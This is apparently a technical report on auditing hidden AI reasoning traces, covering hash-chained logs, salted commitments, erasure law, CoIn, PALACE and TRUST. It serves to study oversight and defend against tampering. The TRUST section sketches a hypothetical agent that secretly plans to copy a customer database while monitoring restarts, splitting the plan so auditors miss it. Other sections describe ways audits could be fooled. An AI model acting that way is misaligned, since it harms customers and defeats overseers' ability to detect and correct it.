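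Chrome's rules account for such losses. When the browser began accepting logs with a newer design, it still required at least one timestamp from a log with the older design. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, explains that this requirement protected websites' certificates in case several of the new logs failed at the same time. By November 2025, Chrome was discussing whether to drop it.

### What the log guarantees

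Nobody can change a past entry unnoticed if someone compares tree heads. More exactly, suppose an auditor has saved a tree head covering n entries and later accepts a valid consistency proof between it and a newer one. Both trees then have the same first n entries in the same order, unless someone has found two inputs with the same hash.

Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular tree head can freely change the entries it covers. Auditors don't have to check every head, as long as the operator can't predict which ones they will choose. If they check a random 1% of heads and the operator tampers on 500 separate occasions, the chance of escaping detection every time is about 0.7%. An operator can still destroy its records, and auditors will know that they are missing but won't be able to recover them.

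The guarantee can also weaken with age. If someone learns to find collisions in a hash function, every record that depends on it becomes doubtful. Haber and Stornetta suggested renewing a timestamp before then by having a newer system stamp the old certificate. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta later corrected this. The new system has to stamp the document and the certificate together, because otherwise a forger could match a different document to the old certificate.

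The tree also can't show that the log is complete. Certificate Transparency solves this through browsers, which refuse certificates without timestamps from a log, so website owners have a strong reason to get their certificates logged. A log of internal company records has no such pressure unless somebody creates it, for example by refusing to accept any result whose record isn't in the log.

The log doesn't show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it. A fraudulent certificate gets a valid inclusion proof, just as a legitimate one does. The date is also limited evidence because, as Haber and Stornetta note, a timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain time, but its author may have written it much earlier.

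They did find one situation in which logging makes a record's contents more credible. A company that handles thousands of documents a day usually can't tell which of them will turn out to be incriminating. If it logs all of them as it creates them, it will be too late to alter the incriminating ones by the time it knows which they are. This doesn't help when the company can guess in advance what an investigator will look for, because it can falsify the relevant documents before logging them.

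## Hash-chained records of AI reasoning

Certificate logs hold public documents, so anyone can read an entry and object to it. A log of reasoning traces must keep the traces secret but still let an auditor check one months later. The provider can do this by logging a commitment to each trace and storing the text elsewhere.

Several people have proposed record formats for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs and using online services. Most of the proposals are Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the internet's technical standards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), one of the more detailed proposals, links each session's records in a hash chain and has an optional field for a hash of the reasoning trace.

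### What a record contains

An auditor needs to connect a trace to one request and to whatever the model did next. A record would therefore contain:

- a *request identifier*, which is a random number chosen by the customer's software
- a *sequence number*, which is the record's position in the log
- the times when the request arrived and the model finished
- the model version and its settings
- the prompt, the trace and the answer
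- any *tool calls*, which are the model's requests to run a program or use an outside service.

If the provider chose the identifiers, it could give the same record to two customers who asked the same question and log only one of the requests.

The provider makes a separate commitment to each confidential item by hashing it with a different random string, called a salt, and puts only the hash in the log. Because the salts differ, the provider can later reveal the trace to an auditor without letting the auditor test guesses about the prompt. The provider stores the text and the salts in an ordinary database, where it can delete them.

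An extra space would change the hash, so Sharif requires a standard way of writing out each record before hashing it. A reasoning log should also cover the exact sequence of tokens, because different tokens can spell the same text and an auditor needs the original ones to rerun the model.

The provider also has to choose how soon to register each record. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft on logging the requests that AI systems refuse, suggests registering records daily for voluntary transparency, within minutes for regulated companies and within seconds for high assurance. Daily registration would do little to protect the trace of an afternoon incident, because the provider could still rewrite it that evening before registering it.

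Records of an agent's decisions should exist before the agent acts. Under Sharif's first version, from March 2026, an operator could write every record after the agent had acted and still comply. The August revision requires high-risk systems to record the decision before any action that changes an outside system or moves money.

In Sharif's own benchmarks, each record took about 2 milliseconds, including a signature, and a timestamp from an outside service took 50 to 200 milliseconds. Sharif works for a security company and doesn't describe the tests in detail. But even 200 milliseconds is short compared with the seconds or minutes a model spends reasoning, and one timestamp can cover a tree head for thousands of records.

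Witnesses see only the tree heads, so regulators and even rival companies could serve as witnesses without learning what the traces contain. However, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that registering even a bare hash discloses that an interaction took place at a certain time. The size of the log would also show competitors how many requests the provider handles. Dummy records could hide that number, but the provider could then pass off a real trace as a dummy, so each record would need a sealed label that an auditor could open.

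### One trace from generation to disclosure

Suppose a company asks its coding agent to free some disk space. At 14:00:00 its software sends the request to the provider, which logs an opening record, number 48,211,907. The model reasons for 40 seconds, decides that a folder of old backups is safe to delete, and issues a tool call to delete it.

Before sending the tool call, the provider seals the trace and the other items in a closing record, number 48,213,350. It then sends the tool call with a signed receipt containing the request identifier, the sequence number and the hashes. The customer's software checks the receipt and then deletes the folder. At 14:01 the provider signs a tree head covering both records, and three of the log's five witnesses add their signatures.

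At 16:00 a database fails, and the company's engineers discover that the folder held the only usable backup. They want to know whether the trace mentions this possibility. The provider now has a reason to remove a sentence such as "this may be the only copy" from the trace.

The company appoints an auditor and hands over its receipt. The provider discloses the trace, its salt and a proof that the closing record is in the log, but not the prompt or anyone else's traces. The auditor does the following:

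1. Check the signature on the receipt and compare the request identifier with the company's own records.
2. Hash the salt with the trace and compare the result with the hash on the receipt.
3. Use the inclusion proof to confirm that the closing record was in the tree at 14:01. For a log of this size, the proof consists of 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.
4. Check the three witnesses' signatures on the tree head.
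5. Compare the tool call in the record with the command that the company's computer logged.

If the provider has removed the sentence since 14:01, the hashes in the second step won't match. The provider could also refuse to disclose the trace or claim to have lost it. The log would still contain the provider's commitment, and a contract could specify a penalty for failing to produce the trace.

If every step succeeds, the auditor knows that the text existed in its present form nearly two hours before anyone discovered the failure, but not that the model wrote it.

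### Why an unsalted hash can be guessed

A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Sharif's format records the details of each tool call as an unsalted hash. In the draft's example, an agent transfers £500. If the hashed details are the amount, the bank's six-digit sort code and an eight-digit account number, someone who knows the amount and the sort code has only 100 million account numbers to try. A modern graphics card can calculate more than 10 billion of these hashes a second, so the search takes about a hundredth of a second. If the sort code is also unknown, there are 100 trillion combinations, and the search takes less than three hours.

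The drafts' own examples illustrate the problem. In Sharif's sample record, the reasoning hash begins with 6b86b273ff34fce1, as does the SHA-256 hash of the single character "1". In Kamimura's example, the prompt hash matches that of "Hello World!", and the hash for the person making the request matches that of an empty text. These are placeholders, but a genuine prompt of a few common words would be just as easy to identify.

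Someone who had obtained a copy of a trace, for example by extracting it from an encrypted block, could use the unsalted hash to confirm that the copy was genuine. A trace of several thousand words is too long to guess from scratch, but short traces that follow a template are easier to guess, particularly if only a name or a date changes.

A secret salt prevents all of these attacks. With a random 256-bit salt, an attacker would have to try about 10^77 salts for every guess at the text. Each record needs a new salt, because anyone who learned a reused one from a single disclosure could test guesses about all the other records. Kamimura instead recommends access controls, query limits and short retention. These measures help when the attacker has to query the log's operator, but not when the attacker has a copy of the hashes.

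### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

Reasoning traces contain personal data, and Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often entitles people to have such data erased. Removing an entry would break an append-only log, but a provider can delete the text and the salt from its database and leave the hash in the log. Proofs for other records still work because they need only the hash. Without the salt, even someone who knows the exact text can't show that the hash was computed from it.

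The provider has to delete both the text and the salt, along with every backup. If it deletes only the text, anyone who finds the salt can guess at the text and check each guess against the hash. The provider also has to keep names, account numbers and customer identifiers out of the readable part of the record.

Sealing a trace in small parts allows more selective erasure. Slides from the IETF's 126th meeting propose removing a single reasoning entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest of the trace.

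A provider that promises zero data retention keeps no database of traces, so it could put the salt inside the encrypted block that the customer stores. If the provider and customer later disagreed about which block was the original, the provider could decrypt the customer's copy, and the logged hash would show whether it contained the committed trace. Erasing the trace would then require the customer to delete the block or the provider to destroy a key used only for that customer.

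In Sharif's draft, the operator instead replaces a deleted record with a *tombstone*. This keeps the record's identifier and time, gives the reason for deletion, and includes the old record's hash so that the chain can still be checked. The draft also recommends keeping a "content fingerprint", an unsalted hash of the full content, as proof that the content existed. If the content was short or predictable, anyone with the tombstone may be able to recover it by hashing guesses, which would undo much of the erasure.

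Lawyers disagree about whether the hash that remains after the salt is deleted is still personal data. In *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques*, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, classed hashing with a secret key that is later deleted as pseudonymisation. Data protection law still applies to pseudonymised data. France's data protection authority considered a similar method in its 2018 guidance on blockchains, which are also append-only. It said that deleting the text and the secret wasn't strictly erasure, because something stayed on the chain, but that it had nearly the same effect.

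A 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, gives providers a better argument. The court held that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it; it depends on whether the holder can reasonably identify the person. If nobody has the salt or the text, it is hard to see how anyone could identify the person from the hash. But the case concerned coded comments that an EU agency had sent to a consultancy, not hashes in a permanent log, so a regulator could still take the stricter view.

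Erasure can also destroy evidence. A provider could delete an embarrassing trace and claim that a user had asked it to. The GDPR lets companies keep data they need for legal claims or legal obligations, so the provider could suspend deletion once someone reports an incident. It should also log each erasure with a reason, as Sharif proposes, so that an auditor can ask for the matching user request and notice if erasures cluster around incidents.

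### Missing records

The provider can leave a record out of the log. To address this, Kamimura proposes logging every request before the system decides how to handle it. The system must then log exactly one outcome for each request, either an answer, a refusal or an error. Suppose a log shows 60,000 requests in an hour, with 59,100 answers, 850 refusals and 40 errors. The outcomes add up to 59,990, so the provider has to explain why ten are missing.

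This method suits reasoning traces because the provider has to log the request before it knows what the trace will contain. If it dislikes the trace, it can't drop the record unnoticed. It could falsely report an error instead, so error records should also include a commitment to whatever the model had written by then.

Kamimura concedes that the method can't detect a request that the provider never logged. The totals also match if the provider removes both a request and its outcome, although witnessed tree heads would expose a removal made after the records entered the log. Sharif's format is weaker here because every session starts a new hash chain, so an operator could delete a whole session without breaking any other chain. Sharif recommends storing each session's final hash elsewhere, but the format doesn't require it.

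Sequence numbers reveal missing records only for requests that received a number. Customers' receipts can reveal the others. If each customer independently has a 1% chance of checking a receipt against the log, a provider that omits 300 records it gave receipts for has about a 5% chance of escaping detection. The provider could avoid this risk by not giving receipts, so customers' software would have to refuse answers without one, much as browsers refuse unlogged certificates.

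This arrangement works only with an outside customer. When a provider runs its own agents on internal research, nobody outside the company has a receipt to check.

Auditors can also compare the log with the provider's bills. If each record includes a sealed count of reasoning tokens, a month's counts should add up to the number of tokens customers paid for. Panfilov and colleagues found that the traces they recovered were usually very close to the billed length, so large discrepancies would be suspicious. The provider produces both sets of figures, but falsifying the bills would either cost it money or overcharge its customers. This check again doesn't cover internal work unless the company meters it another way.

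Records of actions provide a more independent comparison. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user, the agent and any outside service each keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The request passes through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and comparing their records could show which one made the mistake. To check a reasoning log, an auditor would look in it for the trace behind each action that an outside service recorded.

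An outside service can't report reasoning that led to no action. A model might consider copying a customer's data and decide against it, and a provider could omit that trace without creating any mismatch. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture fails if a service refuses to keep records or if all the operators collude. The shared identifier can also compromise privacy by revealing who took part in a task and roughly how large it was.

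### Altered and invented traces

A complete log can still contain false traces, and a customer who holds only a sealed commitment can't tell whether the provider edited the text before sealing it.

Haber and Stornetta argue that a company doesn't know which documents will later incriminate it. This is less reassuring for reasoning traces, because providers already run automated monitors over them. A monitor that can flag a sentence about deceiving the user could also trigger that sentence's removal before the provider commits to the trace.

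Committing to the reasoning trace in pieces would make it harder for the provider to falsify. The provider might log a hash every few seconds while the model is still reasoning, so it would have to commit to the beginning of the trace before seeing the end. It could still edit each piece before logging its hash, but the edited pieces would have to remain consistent with reasoning the model hadn't yet produced.

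Sharif recommends having a separate program write the records, as do Kühlewind and Birkholz. Sharif says such a program has "no incentive to omit or alter records", which isn't true if the same company runs the program and the model. A customer could run the program instead, but it would receive only the tool calls, the answer and the encrypted block. Recording the trace itself requires access to the provider's servers. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, argues for independent custody of evidence because operators can change the logs they control. Independent custody would protect the records only after the custodian receives them.

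The provider could also commit to text that the model never produced, such as a justification for the answer written by a second model. The hash, the timestamp and every signature would still be valid. Checking the token count against the bill would rule out some crude forgeries, but a forger could produce text of the right length.

To rule this out, the auditor needs evidence about the computation that produced the text. The provider might supply a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated it, or run the model in a secure enclave. The chips could also make the commitments themselves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed this for training. Chips would occasionally record a hash of the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) in their memory. Developers would keep transcripts of their training runs, and inspectors would check whether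 the transcripts accounted for the hashes on a sample of chips.

Adapting this to reasoning traces would require much more frequent records. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so occasional snapshots are likely to catch it, but a few chips may generate a single trace in less than a minute. The chips would have to hash every token as they generated it, along with the model's identity, before the provider's other software could change anything. That would make traces much harder to alter or invent. It would also expose omitted traces, but only if inspectors had a complete list of the provider's chips. A chip missing from the list could generate traces without leaving a record that an auditor would see.

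### Proposed standards and their use

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is the furthest along of the relevant standards, though it isn't specific to AI. It is an architecture for logging signed statements about products such as software. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) describes it, and the IETF published it as RFC 9943 in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt proving that the statement is there.

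A provider could use SCITT for reasoning traces by putting only a commitment in the signed statement. It would still need rules about what to log and when, because a transparency service has no record of how many requests the provider received. For this reason, Kamimura's draft assigns auditors to match requests with outcomes.

Proposals to apply such logs to AI are at a much earlier stage. Those by Sharif, Kamimura, and Kühlewind and Birkholz are Internet-Drafts submitted by individuals, and the IETF had not adopted any of them as of their August to October 2026 versions. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, and posting one doesn't imply that the IETF endorses it.

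*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) deals most directly with reasoning. Its format has a separate entry type for reasoning traces, alongside messages, tool calls and tool results, and a signature covers the whole record. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026), an early working copy, reports that the format was based on 1,452 recorded sessions from five agent systems. This suggests that the format can represent what existing agents record, but it doesn't show that auditors have used it. A reasoning entry holds a trace only where one is available, so an agent that uses a model with hidden reasoning may have nothing to put there. The later draft also warns that a visible trace may differ from the reasoning that produced the agent's actions.

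Other proposals deal with refusals. Kamimura's responds to a January 2026 incident involving Grok, xAI's chatbot. By Kamimura's account, Grok generated millions of harmful images while the company said its moderation was working, and outsiders couldn't check this. A log of refusals would have given them some evidence, though only about the requests that the company chose to log. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) proposes signed reports of test attacks on an agent's safeguards, including the reason the system gave for refusing each one.

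There is little evidence that anyone relies on these formats. Kamimura states in the October version that there are no known external implementations. The organisation behind the draft has published a proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft's requirements. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted these records as evidence. Sharif thanks independent developers for building production software on the first version, but doesn't name them or their products.

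### What the EU AI Act requires

Sharif presents the format as a way to comply with the EU AI Act, which imposes logging duties on high-risk AI systems such as those that screen job applicants. Three articles matter most:

- *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use.
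- *Article 19* requires the company that supplies the system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise.
- *Article 26* places the same duty on the organisation that uses the system.

None of these articles mentions reasoning traces, and none requires hashes, signatures or any other means of detecting later edits. Their wording would let a company keep its logs in an ordinary database that its administrators can change. Article 12 leaves the choice of events largely open, and lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the database searched. A regulator might still argue that a trace showing a dangerous plan is an event relevant to identifying a risk.

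Sharif's account of the law is unreliable on this point. The draft's compliance table applies the biometric list to high-risk systems in general. Sharif also writes that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards. That requirement was in the European Commission's 2021 proposal but isn't in Article 12 as adopted.

The August revision also gives 2 August 2026 as the duties' start date, although legislators had already postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

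Some industry guidance is more specific about reasoning. Birkholz and colleagues, who compared eleven laws, standards and sets of guidance, quote advice for the payment card industry that logs should be sufficient to audit an AI system's "prompt inputs and reasoning process". The quoted advice does not cover how to protect those logs from alteration.

Even if read broadly, the AI Act may not cover hidden traces. A company that sells a recruitment system often builds it on another company's model, and Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the control of the seller or the user. If the model company keeps the traces, neither the seller nor the user has the text. The Act has separate rules for companies that make general-purpose models, but those rules don't include Article 12's logging duty.

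## Checking fragments of a hidden trace: CoIn and TRUST

A commitment in a log fixes a reasoning trace without revealing its contents. An auditor can learn more if the provider opens a few randomly chosen fragments and keeps the rest sealed. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to billing. Customers pay for reasoning tokens they can't see, which often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. One evaluation run of OpenAI's o3 model used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. A dishonest provider could report more tokens than the model generated, or pad the trace with text that costs almost nothing to produce.

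### How CoIn works

The system, built at the University of Maryland, relies on *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor chooses the embedding model and sees the prompt, the answer and the bill, but not the trace. An audit has five steps:

1. The provider divides the trace into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It computes an embedding for each block and another for each token.
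2. It joins each token's embedding to the embedding of its block and hashes the result. These hashes form the bottom row of a hash tree like those in certificate logs, and the provider sends the root to the auditor.
3. A customer who doubts a bill picks 30% of the blocks at random, and 10% of the tokens in each. The provider opens the embeddings of these blocks and tokens and supplies inclusion proofs.
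4. One small classifier compares the sampled tokens with their block, and another compares the block with the answer.
5. If the scores are high enough, the audit ends and the bill stands. Otherwise the customer picks another block, and continues until a round passes or no blocks are left. The auditor flags the provider only if every round fails, and the customer can then ask for the original text.

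The inclusion proofs reveal a false token count. A provider that billed for 5,000 tokens but put only 2,000 in the tree could not produce a proof for position 4,000.

The classifiers are meant to catch padding. Each receives two embeddings, *a* and *b*, along with their difference, their element-by-element product and their cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well the two texts fit together. When a classifier compares tokens with their block, *a* is the average embedding of all the sampled tokens.

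### What the experiments found

Sun and colleagues used traces from DeepSeek's open R1 model on medicine, programming, mathematics and general reasoning, so they could compare the results with the real text. They padded the traces in five ways:

- tokens chosen at random from the vocabulary
- tokens with embeddings similar to those in the prompt, trace or answer
- tokens copied from the prompt, trace or answer
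- passages of reasoning taken from other problems
- passages retrieved from other documents because they resembled the prompt, trace or answer.

CoIn's average detection rate for padded traces reached 94.7% when the provider added three fake tokens for every real one, which would quadruple the bill for reasoning. CoIn detected 40.1% of cases when the provider forged 10% of the tokens.

According to the paper's summary, these audits expose under 40% of the embeddings and under 4% of the tokens. Those figures come from honest traces with 256-token blocks, where audits opened 38% of the blocks on average. With 1,024-token blocks, the share rose to 49%. The researchers measured exposure using a simple rule that averages the scores, whereas the 94.7% comes from a trained model that combines them. If a trace fails every round, the audit opens all of its blocks, and an honest provider whose trace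 fails by mistake has to show the customer the text.

### What random checks can catch

If a fraction *f* of the tokens is forged and an auditor recognises every forged token it sees, the chance that *k* random checks find none is (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 10% forged and 20 checks, this is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The length of the trace hardly matters, but the share of forged tokens matters a great deal:

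| Share forged | 20 checks miss all | 100 checks miss all | 500 checks miss all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

The same arithmetic applies to cryptographic proofs that check only a sample of a computation.

CoIn makes far more than 20 checks. A trace of 17 blocks has about 4,350 tokens, and a first round that opens five blocks samples about 125 of them. If forged tokens were scattered at random and CoIn recognized every one it sampled, it would miss a 10% forgery about two times in a million. It actually misses one 60% of the time, so the number of samples can't be the main problem.

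The main problem is recognizing forged tokens. The token classifier receives only an average, which barely changes when a dozen forged tokens are spread over five blocks. Some forged tokens also fit their surroundings well. The classifier identified padding only 75% of the time when it consisted of tokens copied from the same exchange.

The classifiers also reject genuine reasoning, with the block classifier misjudging 12% of honest blocks and the token classifier 17%. If a single failed test flagged a provider and the errors were independent, only about one honest trace in five would pass a round of five blocks. CoIn therefore gives providers repeated chances to pass, which protects honest ones but lets many small forgeries through.

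A provider could improve its chances further by concentrating the padding in a few blocks. If it fills two of the 17 blocks with fake text, a random sample of five blocks misses both 49% of the time, however good the classifiers are.

A 40% detection rate may still be useful for billing, because a provider has to overcharge on many requests to make much money. A customer who audits ten of those requests has a 99.4% chance of detecting at least one overcharge. The customer would also need to know how often the audit flags honest traces, because false alarms also accumulate over repeated audits. A safety auditor may be looking for one sentence in one trace, and so wouldn't get ten attempts.

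CoIn's relevance tests are also poorly suited to safety. Sun and colleagues gave a language model the text of honest blocks that the classifier had wrongly rejected, and it also classified 36.7% of them as unrelated to the answer. Real reasoning includes dead ends, and a passage in which a model considers deceiving the user and decides against it may have little to do with the final answer, so CoIn would treat it as suspected padding.

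None of the five strategies has a cheap model write plausible reasoning about the actual problem. Such text would be relevant to the answer and probably hard for the classifiers to reject. The provider computes all the embeddings, and the auditor has no independent evidence that they came from text the billed model generated. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness in three recent token-auditing schemes. In the most permissive setting, a provider could inflate hidden reasoning by 1,469% on average without detection, because it supplied all the evidence.

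### What embeddings reveal

An embedding isn't encrypted, so an auditor can easily recover the text of a single token from it. DeepSeek-R1's vocabulary has roughly 130,000 tokens, and the auditor can compute all their embeddings in advance and look up the one it receives. Sun and colleagues therefore count an opened token as visible.

The inclusion proofs can reveal more tokens than the provider meant to open. Each proof contains the hash of the neighbouring token's entry, and the published algorithm adds no salt. The auditor already has the block's embedding, which is half of that entry, so it can try the 130,000 possible tokens until one gives the right hash. The next hash covers a pair of tokens, and a graphics card can try all of the roughly 17 billion combinations in a few seconds. If the auditor's computer reproduces the embeddings exactly, opening a random 10% of a block's tokens reveals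 about 34% of them. A secret salt in each entry would prevent this.

Recovering a whole block from its embedding is harder. Sun and colleagues tested this on 100 mathematics samples. They retrieved Wikipedia passages with embeddings close to the block's, then asked a language model to reconstruct the block from these passages, the question, the answer and the visible tokens. The reconstructions shared little wording with the originals, scoring about 0.04 on BLEU, a measure of matching phrases that runs from 0 to 1. Their BERTScore, which compares meaning, was 0.83, and the researchers conclude that the reconstructions preserved the core meaning.

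That experiment doesn't show how much the embedding contributed, because the language model also had the question and answer, and the researchers report no comparison in which it had only those. They also didn't try a program trained specifically to turn embeddings back into text.

The best-known program of this kind is Vec2Text, described in *ctELM* (2026). One model guesses the text, and a second repeatedly corrects the guess by comparing its embedding with the target embedding. After enough corrections, the method can accurately recover short texts. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted Vec2Text to newer commercial embedding models. For the most exposed of these models, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and spaces at the ends.

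These texts were 60 to 80 characters long, while a 256-token block has roughly 1,000 characters. Elaasar and Lopes also caution that they tested one form of attack and didn't measure how often it recovers sensitive details. An auditor is therefore unlikely to recover a full CoIn block word for word with this method, but could probably learn the topic and perhaps some details. Smaller blocks let an audit open a smaller share of the trace, but they make each embedding easier to turn back into text.

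CoIn's auditor is well placed to try such an attack. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reviews earlier attacks and finds that they all need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. CoIn's auditor chooses the model and can create as many pairs as it likes.

The provider could add noise to the embeddings before committing to them. *TextCrafter* (2025), which proposes a defence of this kind, describes a conflict between preventing people from recovering the text and keeping the embedding useful for its intended purpose. CoIn's classifiers already misjudge many honest blocks, so they can tolerate little further loss of accuracy.

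### PALACE: estimating the length from outside

Many of the same researchers soon tried a method that needs no access to the trace being audited. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that CoIn's hashes offer little assurance when the provider controls the whole process. Their system, PALACE, uses a small language model to estimate from the prompt and answer how many reasoning tokens the provider's model needed. A separate program first sorts the prompt by subject so that PALACE can apply settings trained for mathematics, coding, medicine or general questions.

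Wang and colleagues count an estimate as correct if it is within 33% of the true length. By that standard, a version with 1.5 billion parameters was correct for 88% of general questions, 64% of mathematics problems, 60% of medical questions and 58% of coding tasks. The margin is wide. OpenAI billed 2,624 reasoning tokens for o4-mini's answer to one short problem about a boat, so an estimate could be off by more than 850 tokens and still count as correct.

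PALACE is more useful for estimating totals over many requests, because its overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. Its estimates of total length were off by 5% to 17%, depending on the subject. A far simpler program that used only the lengths of the prompt and answer was off by just 1% to 2% on totals, but was much worse on individual requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that the simpler program had memorised the typical lengths in the dataset. If so, it might do badly on a customer with unusual questions.

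PALACE still requires trust in the provider, which has to supply the examples it learns from, including the prompt, full reasoning and answer for each. The provider may refuse for fear of distillation. A dishonest provider could also supply padded examples, and PALACE would learn to treat inflated lengths as normal. Wang and colleagues assume that someone can verify the examples. Even an accurate estimate would show a safety auditor only that the trace was about the right length, not what it contained.

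### TRUST: dividing a trace among auditors

Some questions require an auditor to read the reasoning itself. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing a trace among many auditors so that none sees all of it. It aims to find faulty or harmful reasoning, even when the answer is correct.

A longer paper from the same group, also titled *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), gives a medical example. Two models calculate a stroke-risk score for a 58-year-old man, and both get the correct score of 2, so an audit of the answers alone would pass both. But one model confuses his age with his weight and a blood test result, skips a rule, and infers high blood pressure from the blood test instead of reading it in his notes.

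TRUST sorts the parts of a trace into five levels. For the problem of integrating x²eˣ, they would look like this:

- *Goal*: compute the integral.
- *Strategy*: apply integration by parts twice.
- *Tactic*: for the first application, set u = x².
- *Step*: apply the formula.
- *Operation*: evaluate the integral of 2eˣ.

A language model divides the trace into segments and records which segments depend on which. Ordinary programs check the operations, language models check the easier reasoning, and people check the hardest segments. Each segment is encrypted with its own key, and in the 2026 design an auditor receives the keys for its own segment and the segments immediately above it.

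Several auditors vote on each segment. To prevent copying, they publish commitments to their votes and reveal the votes only after everyone has committed. A segment passes if about two thirds of the votes approve it, and the trace passes if a large enough weighted share of its segments pass. The 2026 paper adds stricter conditions, such as requiring every segment on the path from the goal to the answer to pass. A blockchain, which many parties maintain jointly, records the votes and results but not the text.

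Auditors also put down a deposit. They earn a fee when they vote with the majority and may lose part of the deposit when they don't. This discourages careless voting, but for most segments the system has no independent way to check whether the majority is right. An expert who spots a subtle flaw that the others miss would be treated as wrong.

### Does TRUST tolerate 30% malicious auditors?

Huang and colleagues say that the voting scheme guarantees correct results with up to 30% malicious participants. Their own assumptions make this doubtful for the segments that people judge. In a worked example from the 2026 paper, five people vote on a segment and four have to be right. One auditor in ten is malicious, and the honest ones make mistakes 30% of the time, so each vote has a 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, chance of being correct.

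The paper reports an 84.7% chance of at least four correct votes, but its formula gives 39%. If 30% of auditors are malicious, the chance falls to 18%. Adding more auditors wouldn't solve this, because on average fewer than two thirds of the votes are correct.

The guarantee for the whole trace can still hold because people judge only 5% to 10% of the segments. Programs and language models judge the rest, and Huang and colleagues assume that these are never malicious and rarely wrong. But people judge the segments that matter most to a safety audit, including unclear strategies and possible dangers. A trace could pass because its arithmetic is correct, even if the human panels misjudged its strategy. The calculation also assumes that auditors make mistakes independently, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that several language models may make the same mistake.

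The experiments didn't reach 30%. On 200 traces with labelled errors, TRUST's verdicts were 72.4% accurate, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote among language models that saw the whole trace. When the researchers reversed 20% of the votes on segments, TRUST's accuracy fell to 63.4% and the majority vote's to 61.4%, a gap smaller than the variation between TRUST's runs.

In another test, on 200 questions from four subjects, TRUST was 34.1% accurate, while a single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, reached 60.9%. However, GPT-OSS-20B approved its own reasoning far more readily than another model's. TRUST did best in an experiment with 15 doctoral students and ten school mathematics problems. It scored 0.89 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, while people working without TRUST scored 0.77.

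### Plans spread across segments

The experiment with the students also tested cutting the traces at random points or into segments of fixed length. The F1 score fell from 0.89 to 0.40, so even for school mathematics, auditors need segments that make sense on their own.

A harmful plan may be spread across several segments. Suppose an agent intends to copy a customer database secretly. In one segment, it notes that the monitoring service restarts at 02:00. In another, it notes that the nightly backup job is allowed to write to outside storage, and in a third, it schedules a copy of the database for 02:00. Each remark is ordinary for an agent that manages servers, and only someone who reads all three can see the plan. If the three segments form a chain, an auditor who can read a segment and the one above it would see at most two of them.

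The language model that divides the trace might detect the plan and describe it at the strategy level. The detection would then be done by a model that has to read the whole trace. A provider that runs this model can influence where the cuts fall and what each auditor sees. If someone else runs it, the provider has to give them the full text. Huang and colleagues tested whether auditors could find faulty reasoning, but not whether they could find a plan hidden across segments.

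### What auditors could recover together

Dividing the trace doesn't protect a secret that fits in one segment. If a segment contains a customer's password, everyone assigned to that segment will read it.

Auditors could also pool their segments. The 2026 paper claims that colluding auditors can't reconstruct a full trace if they make up less than a third of the total. It proposes splitting the keys so that a small group can't obtain keys it wasn't assigned. But auditors have to decrypt their own segments to judge them, and nothing stops them from keeping copies.

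Suppose five randomly chosen auditors read each segment, and 30% of all auditors are colluding. The chance that at least one colluder reads a given segment is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, so the group would recover most of the trace. Even if only 10% were colluding, they would recover about 41%. The colluders could easily sort the segments, because the blockchain records which auditors checked which segments of a trace.

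A partial copy may be enough for a rival company, since Javaheri and colleagues found that student models can learn about as much from approximate traces as from exact ones. The deposits wouldn't discourage copying, because auditors lose money for voting against the majority or failing to reveal a vote, and they can copy a segment without doing either.

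## Zero-knowledge proofs about hidden reasoning: FlashProve-Next

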